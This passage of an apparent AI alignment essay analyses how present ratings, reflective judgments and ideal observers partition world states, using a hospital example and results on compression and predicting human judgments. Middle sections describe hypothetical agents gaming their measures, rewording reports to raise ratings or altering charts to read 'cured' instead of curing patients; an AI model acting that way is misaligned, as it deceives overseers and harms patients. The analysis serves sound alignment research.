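Whether adding a virtue makes the theory circular depends on how one defines the virtue. Kawall proposes that an action is right if an unimpaired, omniscient and virtuous observer would deem it right. If "virtuous" meant "disposed to judge rightly", the definition would explain nothing. Harrison came to think that including any substantive character trait would make the definition circular. Campbell defines benevolence psychologically, as an impartial concern for the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. This avoids the most direct form of circularity, because one can describe such a concern without calling it good.

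But anyone who adds benevolence to the observer concedes that knowledge, imagination and impartiality do not determine the verdict by themselves. The benevolence then decides questions on which ethical theories disagree. Campbell's benevolent observer leads him to a form of utilitarianism on which only welfare has moral value in itself. He also accepts what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are very good.

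In the mountain example, this observer would object to a mother driving the other child only if doing so reduced somebody's welfare, for instance by making her own child feel betrayed. A theorist who thinks parental loyalty matters even when it makes nobody better off would have to give the observer a different trait, and would get a different partition.

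## How finely each target divides the world

Having every judge divide the same set of states makes it easier to see how much the targets differ. In one hypothetical example, the outcome of an operation has five yes-or-no features.

| Feature | Meaning of "yes" |
|---|---|
| H | The operation cured the patient |
| A | The patient's chart reads "cured" |
| F | The hospital's report gives the survival rate, not the death rate |
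| C | The patient consented |
| R | The patient is a relative of the judge |

The fine state here includes the chart and the report because they are objects in the hospital, and the agent's new model covers them along with everything else. Five yes-or-no features give 2⁵ = 32 fine states. If all 32 are equally likely, each feature carries 1 bit and a full description takes 5 bits. Equal likelihood is unrealistic, since it makes the chart no more accurate than a coin toss, but it makes the partitions easy to compare.

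Suppose also that each judge gives a different rating to every combination of the features they respond to, and ignores the other features.

| Target | Features that affect the rating | Cells | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present ratings | A, F, R | 8 | 3 |
| Informed but unreflective judgments | H, C, F, R | 16 | 4 |
| Informed and reflective judgments | H, C, R | 8 | 3 |
| Disinterested observer | H, C | 4 | 2 |
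| Observer who counts only cures | H | 2 | 1 |

Present raters judge from the chart and the report, and they know whether the patient is family, but nobody tells them about consent. Fully informed raters also know about the cure and the consent, but the wording of the report still influences them. After reflection, they ignore the wording but still favor their relatives. The disinterested observer also ignores whether the patient is related to the judge.

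These cell counts are upper limits. For example, a judge who approves of cures with consent and condemns everything else equally responds to two features but has only two cells. The third row assumes that reflection removes the effect of wording. In the experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, a pause and encouragement to rethink the case did not remove this effect, so after that kind of reflection the target would still have 16 cells.

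### Information can merge states

In the example, better information doubles the number of cells from 8 to 16, but the new partition is not a finer version of the old one. Present raters give different ratings to two uncured patients who differ only in that one has a chart that wrongly reads "cured", while informed judges give them the same rating. Informed judges can also distinguish two patients whose charts both read "cured" when the operation cured only one of them, which present raters can't do.

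The chart stops mattering because present raters used it only as evidence of a cure. Once a judge knows H, learning A changes nothing:

P(y, given H, A, C, F and R) = P(y, given H, C, F and R)

Philosophers say in such cases that H screens off A. Information can therefore merge states that differed only in how they looked.

A judge who valued honest records for their own sake would still take the chart into account after learning about the cure. That judge would use all five features, so the informed partition would have 32 cells and refine the present one. Whether more information only splits cells, without merging any, therefore depends on whether people cared about a feature in itself or as a sign of something else. We can't tell which from present ratings, because both kinds of rater prefer a chart that reads "cured".

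After the second row, each partition in the table refines the next, so every idealization only merges cells. This holds in the example but not in general. Someone who knew about the lack of consent but gave it no weight might come to care about it after reflection, which would split cells.

Present ratings and reflective judgments each divide states into 8 cells (3 bits), but the only feature they share is R. An agent that knows a state's cell under present ratings has only a 1 in 4 chance of guessing its cell under reflective judgments. The number of cells therefore doesn't show whether one target can stand in for another.

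### When the idealized partition refines the present one

The idealized partition refines the present one exactly when present ratings depend on the fine state only through the idealized judgment. To prove this, let v(x) be the idealized verdict on state x, and suppose that for every rating y

P(y, given x) = g(y, v(x))

for some function g. Take two states x and x′ in the same idealized cell. Then v(x) = v(x′), so

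P(y, given x) = g(y, v(x)) = g(y, v(x′)) = P(y, given x′)

for every rating y, and the two states share a present cell. Every idealized cell therefore lies inside one present cell, which is what refinement means. Conversely, if the idealized partition refines the present one, all states with the same verdict v have the same distribution of ratings. We can call that distribution g(y, v), and the condition holds.

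Suppose also that each idealized verdict produces a different distribution of ratings. Two states in the same present cell have the same distribution, so they have the same idealized verdict and share an idealized cell. Each partition then refines the other, so the two are identical and idealization adds no distinctions.

Random mistakes don't necessarily violate either condition. Like the noise in repeated ratings, they can narrow the gaps between cells without merging them. If raters reversed an idealized judge's yes-or-no verdicts 90% of the time, the cells would still be the same. The agent would then need idealization to find out which cell is better, but not to draw the cells.

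Systematic influences break the first condition. In the example, the chart and the wording affect present ratings even among states with the same reflective verdict. Uneven noise can also break it.

A designer can sometimes repair this. Suppose the hospital makes its charts perfectly accurate and chooses the wording of each report by a coin toss, so that it is no longer a fixed feature of the state. Eight combinations of H, C and R remain. Present ratings now depend only on the cure and on kinship, which gives 4 cells. Reflective judgments split each of these in two, giving 8. If the report also mentions consent and raters respond to it, the two partitions coincide. The hospital could then use a survey to find the distinctions that reflective judges would make, without idealizing anyone, but it could still get the values wrong. Raters might consider treatment without consent only slightly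 worse, yet find it intolerable after reflection.

If idealized judges are not always certain, v(x) can stand for the whole distribution of their verdicts, and the proof still works. But refinement is then a weaker relation than garbling, which *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) discusses. One signal is a garbling of another if somebody who sees only the second could reproduce the first by adding randomness. David Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when the second signal is at least as useful for every decision, whatever the decision-maker wants and however likely the states are.

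Suppose idealized judges accept three states with probabilities of 0%, 50% and 100%, and present raters accept them with probabilities of 10%, 90% and 20%. Both targets separate all three states, so their partitions are identical. But present ratings are not a garbling of idealized verdicts, because an agent cannot reproduce them by adding randomness to a single idealized verdict. To match the present raters on the first and third states, it would have to accept 10% of the time after a rejection and 20% of the time after an acceptance. It would then accept the middle state 15% of the time instead of 90%. An agent that hears one idealized verdict on each state could therefore still learn something from a present rating, but an agent that already knows which cell of the partition the state is in could not.

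When the idealized partition does not refine the present one, some decisions should be based on the present ratings, even if the idealized judgments are wiser. For example, a hospital that wants to predict next month's complaints should look at A, F and R, because people will react to those.

### Surplus cells and lost distinctions

A partition that is too fine for the judgment a designer eventually settles on is much easier to correct than one that is too coarse. Suppose an agent stores the 16-cell informed label, and its designer later decides that the wording of a report should not count. The agent can ignore F and merge the cells in pairs, which leaves the 8 reflective cells.

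Suppose instead that it stored the present label, and the designer decides that consent should count. Each present cell contains four fine states, two with consent and two without, so any rule that uses only the labels will be right about a patient's consent at most half the time. This is an instance of the easy half of Blackwell's theorem. One can use the finer label to make any decision that the coarser one allows, by first merging the finer label's cells, so processing a signal after receiving it never makes it more useful.

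An agent that still has its detailed world model can draw a new partition for future cases. But it can't recover the details of anything it stored only by cell, such as the outcomes of old cases or the values it learned for them. If it recorded 10,000 operations only as A, F or R, its records don't show which patients consented. It also can't undo treatments it gave because its label ignored consent.

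Uncertainty about which target is right is a good reason to err on the side of too many distinctions. But extra cells make the estimate for each cell less precise. If 800 ratings are divided evenly, each cell gets 100 ratings when there are 8 cells and only 25 when there are 32. If about half of the ratings are favorable, the standard error of a cell's acceptance rate rises from 5 to 10 percentage points.

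Extra cells can also be dangerous, depending on where the values come from. An agent that keeps F and takes its values from present ratings can improve its score by changing the wording of the report. If it takes its values from reflective judges, both wordings get the same value and the extra cells do no harm. A designer who keeps a distinction as a precaution should therefore make sure the agent does not also treat it as a goal.

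The rule about processing applies only to a label the agent already has. Simplifying the description before a judge sees it can make the label more useful. Rauh and colleagues construct a case with three hidden states, in which a yes-or-no signal guides a choice between two actions. One action earns a reward of 1 in the second state, the other earns 1 in the third, and neither earns anything in the first. The signal is good at identifying the first state, where the choice makes no difference, but often fails to distinguish the other two. Replacing the first two states with a single merged state before the signal responds lowers the information it carries about the original states from about 0.66 bits to 0.31, but raises the best average reward from 0.375 to 0.5.

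Not telling raters that a patient is their relative might help in a similar way. Their ratings would distinguish fewer states, but might match the quality of the treatment more closely.

### Combining several targets

A designer who can't choose between two targets can keep the distinctions of both. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) consider partitions of a process's past histories that are used to predict its future. They prove that any partition that predicts as well as the minimal one must refine it, apart from histories with zero probability. The same holds for other targets, so a partition that predicts two targets perfectly must refine the minimal partition for each. The coarsest partition that does so is their common refinement.

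In the example, the common refinement uses every feature that either judge responds to.

| Targets combined | Features kept | Cells | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present ratings and reflective judgments | H, A, F, C, R | 32 | 5 |
| Present ratings and disinterested observer | H, A, F, C, R | 32 | 5 |
| Present ratings and observer who counts only cures | H, A, F, R | 16 | 4 |
| Informed and reflective judgments | H, C, F, R | 16 | 4 |
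| Reflective judgments and disinterested observer | H, C, R | 8 | 3 |

Combining present ratings with reflective judgments distinguishes all 32 fine states. Each label takes 3 bits, but both record R, so together they take 5. The agent therefore gains no simplification from knowing which features matter to these judges. Adding the disinterested observer to the reflective judgments adds no distinctions, because the reflective partition already keeps every one the observer makes.

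So a designer needs few cells to keep the choice between these two idealized targets open, but many more to keep present ratings available as well. The number needed for present ratings grows quickly in more realistic cases because reports differ in many ways besides the rate they give. Suppose that F were 20 separate yes-or-no features, such as the tone of the report or the order of its paragraphs, and that present raters responded to all of them. The reflective partition would still have 8 cells, but present ratings would have 2²², or about 4.2 million, and combining the two would give about 16.8 million.

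If the designer wants present ratings only as a check on the agent, the agent can do less work by planning with the 8 reflective cells and consulting the chart and the report only when it has to predict how people will react.

Any set of partitions has a coarsest common refinement, but Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) prove in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* that for some pairs of noisy signals, there is no least informative signal from which one could reproduce both. An agent that stores one sampled verdict from each of two uncertain judges may therefore have no least informative way to combine them. It avoids this problem if it instead stores the cells, which depend on the probabilities of the verdicts rather than on one sample.

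### Rare distinctions under compression

An agent with limited memory may not be able to store every distinction in a partition, even one that suits its target. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, work out how much it has to store. They start from a partition of the inputs and consider every prediction task that treats the members of a cell alike. The hardest of these tasks is to identify the cell. An agent that can do this can do all the others, so performing every task perfectly requires as many bits, on average, as encoding the cell label.

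An agent can store far less if it keeps only what its tasks depend on. A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses takes 1,000 bits, but if no task depends on their order, the agent needs only the number of heads, which takes about 6 bits. Dubois and colleagues compressed ImageNet images more than 1,000 times as much as JPEG does, without making them harder to classify.

They also show what happens when the agent tolerates some loss. If it may do worse by up to δ bits on each task, it saves exactly δ bits of storage:

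bits needed = bits in the cell label − δ

The formula doesn't determine which distinctions to give up. In the example with equally likely states, an agent that reduces the reflective label from 3 bits to 2 can drop kinship, consent or the cure, and the loss is 1 bit in each case.

With realistic probabilities, the choice is no longer neutral. Suppose the chart is wrong in 1 case in 1,000, with errors equally common in both directions, and that A, F, C and R are still independent and evenly split. For an agent that already knows A, learning H provides on average

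−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits

The common refinement of present and reflective judgments now takes about 4.011 bits. If the agent can store only 4 bits, the most efficient choice is to keep the chart, the wording, consent and kinship, and drop whether the operation cured the patient. The wording of the report takes 1 bit, about 88 times as much as the difference between a real cure and a recorded one.

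This calculation doesn't measure how much harm an error does. In a hospital with 100,000 such operations a year, about 50 uncured patients would have charts that listed them as cured. The figure is 0.011 bits whether those patients lose an afternoon or die because nobody treats them again. Dubois and colleagues' guarantee covers the worst task, but it averages over states, so even a disastrous mistake counts for little if it is rare. Testing the agent's average accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, because losing H would lower its accuracy in identifying cures by only 0.1 percentage points.

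If reflective judgments were the only target, the compressor could keep H instead of A, since either takes 1 bit. The danger arises when A has to stay, either because present ratings are also a target or because the agent can observe the chart directly and has to infer the cure.

Translation without a judge has the same problem, because Wentworth and Lorell also measure errors in average bits. By their standard, "cured" is a function of "the chart reads 'cured'" to within 0.011 bits, about a tenth of the error they allow in their own coin example. An agent could meet a strict tolerance and still translate "cured" as "the chart reads 'cured'".

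*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post on the same theory, gives a more extreme case. Two agents consider a channel that carries a million bits. The first is almost certain that the output copies the input, the second is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input, and each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. The first agent can use the whole message as its latent, and the second can use an empty latent. Under each agent's own probabilities, its latent meets the conditions for naturalness to within about a billionth of a bit, yet the two latents differ by a million bits. A tolerance measured in average bits can therefore allow a difference of almost any size, provided the agent considers the situation where the difference appears rare enough.

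The agent's own behavior can also change how rare a situation is. The chart is wrong once in 1,000 cases when doctors fill it in honestly. If the compressor drops H and the agent then pursues states in which the chart reads "cured", it may find changing charts easier than curing patients. Wrong charts would then become common, and the agent would have no label to distinguish them from correct ones. A designer should therefore estimate how often a distinction will matter under the plans the agent might adopt, as well as under current practice.

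One commenter on the post about tiny mixtures suggests comparing world models by whether they lead to similar policies. Such a rule would keep H whenever a wrong chart calls for different treatment. Horvitz and Klein's tolerance would also keep H if the stakes were high, because it ignores how often each state occurs. A third option is to train the compressor on cases chosen so that half have wrong charts, which raises the value of H from 0.011 bits to one bit. All three require someone to know how much the rare cases matter.

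Once somebody does know, the distinction takes little space to store. With an efficient code, storing H takes 0.011 bits per case, the same amount of information the agent would lose by dropping it. For 1,000 patients this comes to about 11 bits, roughly what it takes to record which one has the wrong chart.

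## How hard each target is to model

An agent can draw a judge's partition only if it can predict that judge's verdicts, which takes four kinds of work. Someone has to collect labels, which are actual verdicts on particular states that the agent can learn from. The agent has to compute predictions for all the unlabeled states, and someone has to check them. Someone also has to identify the target, the set of verdicts the agent should predict, because the evidence may fit several sets.

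### Collecting labels

For present ratings, the cost depends mainly on how close together the states are. Suppose people rate two states on a scale from 0 to 1, and a designer wants to know which has the higher average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far a sample's average is likely to stray from the true one. For n independent ratings with sample average m̂ and true average m,

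P(|m̂ − m| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

If the true averages differ by d, the samples put the states in the right order whenever each sample average is less than d/2 from its true value. So we can set t = d/2 and make the right-hand side equal to a, the error rate the designer accepts for each state:

2 exp(−nd²/2) = a, so n = 2 ln(2/a)/d²

With an error rate of a = 0.05, a gap of 0.1 requires about 740 ratings per state, and a gap of 0.01 requires about 74,000. Cutting the error rate to 0.005 has a much smaller effect, raising the 740 only to about 1,200. Noise narrows gaps and so increases the number of ratings needed. When inconsistent answers shrink a gap from 20 points to 17, as in the earlier example, the number rises from about 185 to 255.

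The formula holds for any spread of ratings, so fewer ratings are enough when most people agree. But no number of ratings can prove that two averages are exactly equal, so a designer who merges states based on a survey always relies on some tolerance for a difference between them.

The total also grows with the number of states. To estimate all 32 states of the hospital example to within 0.05, with a 5% chance that any estimate misses by more, a designer needs about 1,430 ratings for each state, or 46,000 altogether. For the 4.2 million cells that appeared when hospital reports differed in 20 ways, the total is about 16 billion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model called Delphi, which researchers trained on 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. At 740 ratings per state, those judgments would cover about 2,400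 states. The agent therefore has to generalize from labeled states to the rest.

Reflective judgments take far longer to collect. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from the research organization Ought, estimates that one careful judgment could take five hours of thought and research. At that rate, collecting 740 of them for a single state would take 3,700 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, while 740 quick ratings at 30 seconds each take about six hours. The procedures that philosophers and AI researchers have proposed go far beyond five hours of thought. Nobody can collect a label from a person who knows every fact, or from Christiano's simulated thinker after centuries with an unlimited computer.

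An ideal observer provides no labels. People can say what they think such an observer would conclude, but their answers are just current human judgments about a different question. A designer who writes the observer's verdicts as a formula doesn't need labels.

### Predicting what people say now

Some early models predicted moral choices from a short list of features. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used about 12.5 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a driverless car should spare. A model that counted every character equally predicted 57.1% of choices. Giving each kind of character its own weight raised this to 73.2%, and adding penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally raised it to 76.3%. A neural network reached 77.4%, but it beat the simpler models only when trained on more than about 100,000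 decisions.

Agrawal and colleagues looked at where the network did better than their simple model and found principles that the simple model lacked. For example, players usually saved a person over a pet even when the person was crossing illegally. Adding six distinctions of this kind brought the simple model to 77.1%. This is some evidence that a few features determine a judgment, although the game showed players little else.

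Language models can rate cases that nobody has broken down into features. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) disputes that they can stand in for human participants, but it reports an earlier finding that GPT-3.5's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings on 464 moral scenarios. Even predictions this close can be too imprecise for drawing cells. If average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a 0–1 scale, predictions with that correlation typically miss by about 0.08, nearly as much as the gap of 0.1 that takes 740 ratings to detect.

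Models also exaggerate how strongly people favor one option. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, larger models agree closely with the overall preferences in the Moral Machine data, but express them almost deterministically where people's preferences are graded. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, saw something similar when a model answered policy questions as 640 fictional Korean citizens. Practically all of them preferred more flexible work for parents to a higher cap on parental-leave pay, compared with 61% in a real survey. If 65% of people accept one state and 85% accept another, a model that predicts nearly 100% for both will merge them in the partition.

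### Predicting one person's answers

A target that records who gave which rating requires predictions about individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 imitates each participant. The table gives its accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and several comparisons.

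| Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Imitation based on demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Imitation based on the interview | 69.4% |
| Imitation based on the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Another model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

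The imitation's score of 72.8 is about two-thirds of the way from the score for always guessing the most common answer to the person's own consistency score of 79.5. This is a fairer measure than dividing 72.8 by 79.5, which gives 92%, because the same division gives 75% for guessing the most common answer, a method that ignores the individual completely. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested models on personality questionnaires, likewise warns that low average error can come from guessing near the typical score.

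A model can also predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. In the earlier example, where people accidentally reverse 7.6% of their answers, a person's answers in two sessions match only 86% of the time. A model that correctly predicted everyone's steady answers would match either session 92.4% of the time.

The interviews helped predict stated attitudes but not choices in games played for real money. On a 0–1 scale, the imitation based on interviews and surveys differed from people's choices in the games by 0.29 on average. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to simulated players maximizing their earnings more than real people do.

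Moral dilemmas may be harder still. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) used 25 dilemmas, including five pairs that presented the same trade-off in two forms. Participants took the same stance on only about 33% of these pairs. Some pairs differed in more than wording, such as asking for a choice in one version and a rating in the other, so participants may sometimes have had a reason to answer differently. Even so, an agent can hardly find a stable verdict if the person doesn't have one.

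### Fast and slow judgments

Judgments that people reach slowly are expensive to collect as training labels. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) hoped that a model could learn to predict them from many quick judgments and only a few slow ones, because first guesses often resemble later conclusions.

Volunteers answered two kinds of question, always with a probability. Fermi questions required a rough estimate, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and people had to answer without looking anything up. Political questions were about whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and people could search the web. On a Fermi question, people had 15 seconds for a quick answer, another 60 to revise it, and a final 180 to revise it again. For political statements, the periods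 were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The dataset contains more than 25,000 judgments from over 800 people, 18,577 of them on Fermi questions and 7,974 on political statements.

The algorithms had to predict slow judgments that they had not seen. The table gives their mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Prediction of the slow judgment | Fermi | Political |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
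| The correct answer, with complete confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| People's average answer, given whether the statement is true | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| Best algorithm without access to the correct answers | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| The same algorithm, with 97% of slow judgments removed from its training data | 0.114 | 0.127 |

The best algorithm was typically off by 31 percentage points on Fermi questions and 35 on political statements, compared with 37 on both for always answering 50%. It was a regression that pooled everyone's judgments on a question and ignored both who was answering and what the question said. It therefore could not make useful predictions for a question that nobody had answered, which is what an agent faces when it meets a new state.

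In the second row, predicting that people would reach the correct answer worked worse than always answering 50%, because people often remained unsure. So an agent that knows more than people do can't rely on its better world model alone to predict what they will conclude after a few minutes of thought.

Evans and colleagues considered their dataset flawed and unlikely to be a good test for later work. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the researchers could not distinguish real differences between people from noise. A probability for a true-or-false question also carries little information, since people were nearly certain about the easy questions and close to 50% on the hard ones. There were fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the algorithms to learn to use the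 text.

For a better dataset, they recommended tasks that reward longer work, many more judgments per person, and richer answers such as written reviews. They had tried a task closer to a value judgment, asking researchers how useful particular machine-learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. The two tasks they completed concern facts, and eight minutes of web research falls far short of reflective equilibrium.

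### Simulated deliberation

Language models can now read the questions, which removes one of these obstacles, but slow labels are still scarce. Several recent studies simulate the deliberation instead. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), three small models from different companies rated 100 machine-learning conference submissions, discussed each one until they agreed on a score, and then rated it again. Discussion brought their scores closer to the human reviewers' decisions than averaging their separate scores did. The study also tested groups made of copies of one model on two tasks, and those groups gained nothing from discussion.

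These experiments measure accuracy against a known answer. Jang and colleagues instead tested whether models reach the same conclusions as people, using a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 simulated participants from the records of actual survey respondents and had them debate in groups of six. Among the real panelists who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after the briefing materials, and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. In the simulations, initial support ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and debate changed it by up to 18 points. With all six models, a majority opposed resuming by the end.

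The debate may have contributed little to this. When the simulated participants could not see one another's arguments, their final support differed from the debate result by at most 9 points. The simulation also lacked the experts and moderators who took part in the real session, but their absence does not explain why it failed to match even the opening opinions.

In separate tests on policy questions, Jang and colleagues started some groups of simulated citizens with everyone on one side, some evenly split, and some with everyone on the other side. On six of seven questions, all three kinds of group ended close together. But on five of the seven, the real population's opinion fell outside the range of the groups' final positions, and the groups ended on the side that most of the simulated citizens had chosen before any discussion. The convergence seems to reflect the model's own leanings,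 though a designer might mistake it for a sign that reflection converges from any starting point.

Simulated groups can also agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) re-created 100 human groups' discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each simulated member a real participant's initial answer. In comparisons that accounted for differences in participation and scoring, the simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. An agent that used such groups to measure what Yudkowsky calls spread would find agreement where people disagree, and might act on a question it should have left open.

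### Computing an observer's verdict

An ideal observer's judgments can be the easiest to compute. The observer who counts only cures assigns R(x) = 1 if the operation cured the patient and 0 otherwise, so an agent that knows whether the patient was cured needs no model of human psychology. Campbell's benevolent observer is harder to model because the agent must estimate the welfare of everyone affected.

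However, the formula is usable only if its terms correspond to something in the new world model. If "welfare" has no clear counterpart there, the designer faces the original translation problem again. An observer defined by Firth's list of traits is much harder to compute, since the agent would have to simulate a mind that vividly imagines every fact.

### Checking the predictions

A designer can check predictions of present ratings with a new survey. But confirming that the predicted average for one state is within 0.05 of the real average takes about 740 ratings, as many as estimating the average without a prediction. Measuring the average error over a random sample of states takes fewer ratings but can miss rare mistakes. If the agent is badly wrong about one state in 1,000, a random sample of 300 states will include none of those errors 74% of the time.

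Statisticians have a method for making human ratings go further by combining them with predictions. It takes the average prediction for a large group and corrects it by the average error in a smaller group of people who actually answered. With n human answers Y, N further predictions Ŷ, and a weight λ, the estimate is

(average of λŷ over the N predictions) + (average of Y − λŷ over the n people)

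where ŷ is the prediction for each person. If the correlation between predictions and answers is ρ and N is very large, this reduces the variance by at most a fraction ρ².

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) applied this to digital twins, which are language-model imitations of particular people. Their main test used 12 behavioral experiments with two conditions each, and measured how well the twins predicted who would answer above or below the average for their condition. The median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26. Out of 740 ratings, the highest correlation would save about 50 and the median less than one.

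The twins could still have been useful if their averages were reliable, because a partition based on the whole group's ratings doesn't depend on who gave which rating. In a framing experiment, the twins' average effect was close to the human one, at 0.94 standard deviations against 0.76. But in four of the 12 experiments, their effect went in the opposite direction to the human one, so an agent relying on them would have ranked the two conditions in the wrong order. These twins used an older, smaller model. When Wang and colleagues compared six models on a study of political prejudice, newer models and more information about each person improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers needed.

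A model can also predict the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how people and five models judge whistleblowers. The models reproduced some patterns in people's moral judgments, but judged whistleblowing more helpful and less hostile than people did. If verdicts depend on perceived motives, a model that passes a check on familiar cases may fail on states where the motives it attributes lead to a different verdict from the motives people attribute.

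A designer can check predictions of reflective judgments only for procedures short enough to carry out. One such check compared simulated deliberation with a three-day poll, and its result counts against trusting the same simulations over longer periods. A good result would have been weaker evidence for trusting them, because a model could predict three days of discussion correctly and still be wrong about ten years.

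If an ideal observer is written as a formula, a designer can confirm that the agent computes the formula correctly but has no data to check the formula itself against. The observer's traits do allow a partial test, since a disinterested observer's verdict must not change when two people trade places in every respect. Passing this test proves little, because a model that gives every state the same verdict also passes.

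### Identifying the target

Present ratings are easy to identify because the target is whatever people answer once a designer has chosen the raters, descriptions, scale and occasions. Idealized judgments are harder to identify if the agent has to find out what a person values and remove the effect of their mistakes, because the person's values and mistakes both affect the same behavior.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behavior. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The agent learning the person's values sees only the behavior π = p(R) and has to infer R from it.

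Suppose a patient always chooses drug A, which protects memory, over drug B, which damages it. At least four explanations fit.

| What the patient values | How the patient chooses | What would serve those values |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping their memory | Picks the best option | Drug A |
| Losing their memory | Picks the worst option | Drug B |
| Nothing | Chooses A automatically | Either drug |
| Choosing A, for its own sake | Picks the best option | Letting the patient choose A |

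Observing more of a person's behavior would not help identify their reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, and show that any reward function can produce any behavior when paired with some planner. They also use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the agent then does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

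Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out those in the third and fourth rows of the table, because they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, so it cannot be much simpler than the behavior itself. A program that already contains the behavior needs only a few extra lines to produce either of those explanations.

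Simplicity also can't tell the patient's values from their exact opposite. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. This is why the first two rows fit equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than the empty explanations, because it has to specify every bias in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure it. Someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible account in a single symbol, but they would already have to know which account is sensible.

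People often agree when they judge one another's values and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient to infer people's values. In the hospital example, one such assumption would be that raters are making a mistake when a report's wording influences their ratings. The assumption is needed because the ratings alone fit equally well with raters who care about wording.

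The result still allows some idealized judgments to be identified. If the target is what a person would say after three days with balanced briefing materials, that answer is part of the person's behavior, and all four explanations in the table must predict it equally well. The problem arises when a designer tells the agent to remove a person's errors without specifying a procedure for removing them.

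A formula fully specifies an ideal observer's verdicts, but a list of traits may not. Brandt argued that two observers could have all the traits Firth listed and still disagree.

| Cost | Present ratings | Idealized judgments | Ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting labels | About 740 ratings per state for a gap of 0.1, and 74,000 for a gap of 0.01 | Hours per label for short procedures; impossible for very long ones | No labels exist, and a formula needs none |
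| Computing predictions | Often good for group averages, weaker for individuals | Modest gains over guessing in 2018; simulated deliberation has failed to match a real panel | Easy for a formula whose terms the agent can measure, very hard for a list of traits |
| Checking predictions | A new survey, which may miss rare errors | Possible only for procedures that people can carry out | Only partial tests, such as exchanging two people |
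| Identifying the target | Settled by the design of the survey | Settled by a fully specified procedure, but not by an instruction to remove errors | Settled by a formula, but not always by a list of traits |

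## Does idealization assume the values it was meant to supply?

A fully specified idealization procedure gives an agent definite verdicts to predict, but someone has to write the specification. Critics suspect that this person's values determine the outcome when the procedure is used to translate values between world models.

1. Designers use the idealized judgment to settle which distinctions in the new world model matter.
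2. Different idealization procedures settle this differently.
3. No value-free fact selects one procedure.
4. Therefore, whoever selects the procedure supplies the values.

Suppose drug B damages memory but causes less nausea than drug A, and a designer wants the judges to picture these effects vividly, so the designer has them spend a day with former patients. The judges may prefer A if they meet people who have lost memories, and B if they meet people who suffered severe nausea. Either visit would give them accurate information, but the designer chooses which one they make.

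The first premise holds because the partition keeps only the differences that affect the judgment. But two procedures can produce different values and the same cells. If judges accept drugs A and B with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 under one procedure, and 0.3 and 0.9 under another, the drugs fall in separate cells under both. A designer can also postpone choosing a procedure by storing the common refinement of several procedures' partitions. The charge therefore applies mainly to the values that the agent attaches to the cells, though someone still has to decide which procedures to include in the refinement.

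### Hoping that procedures agree

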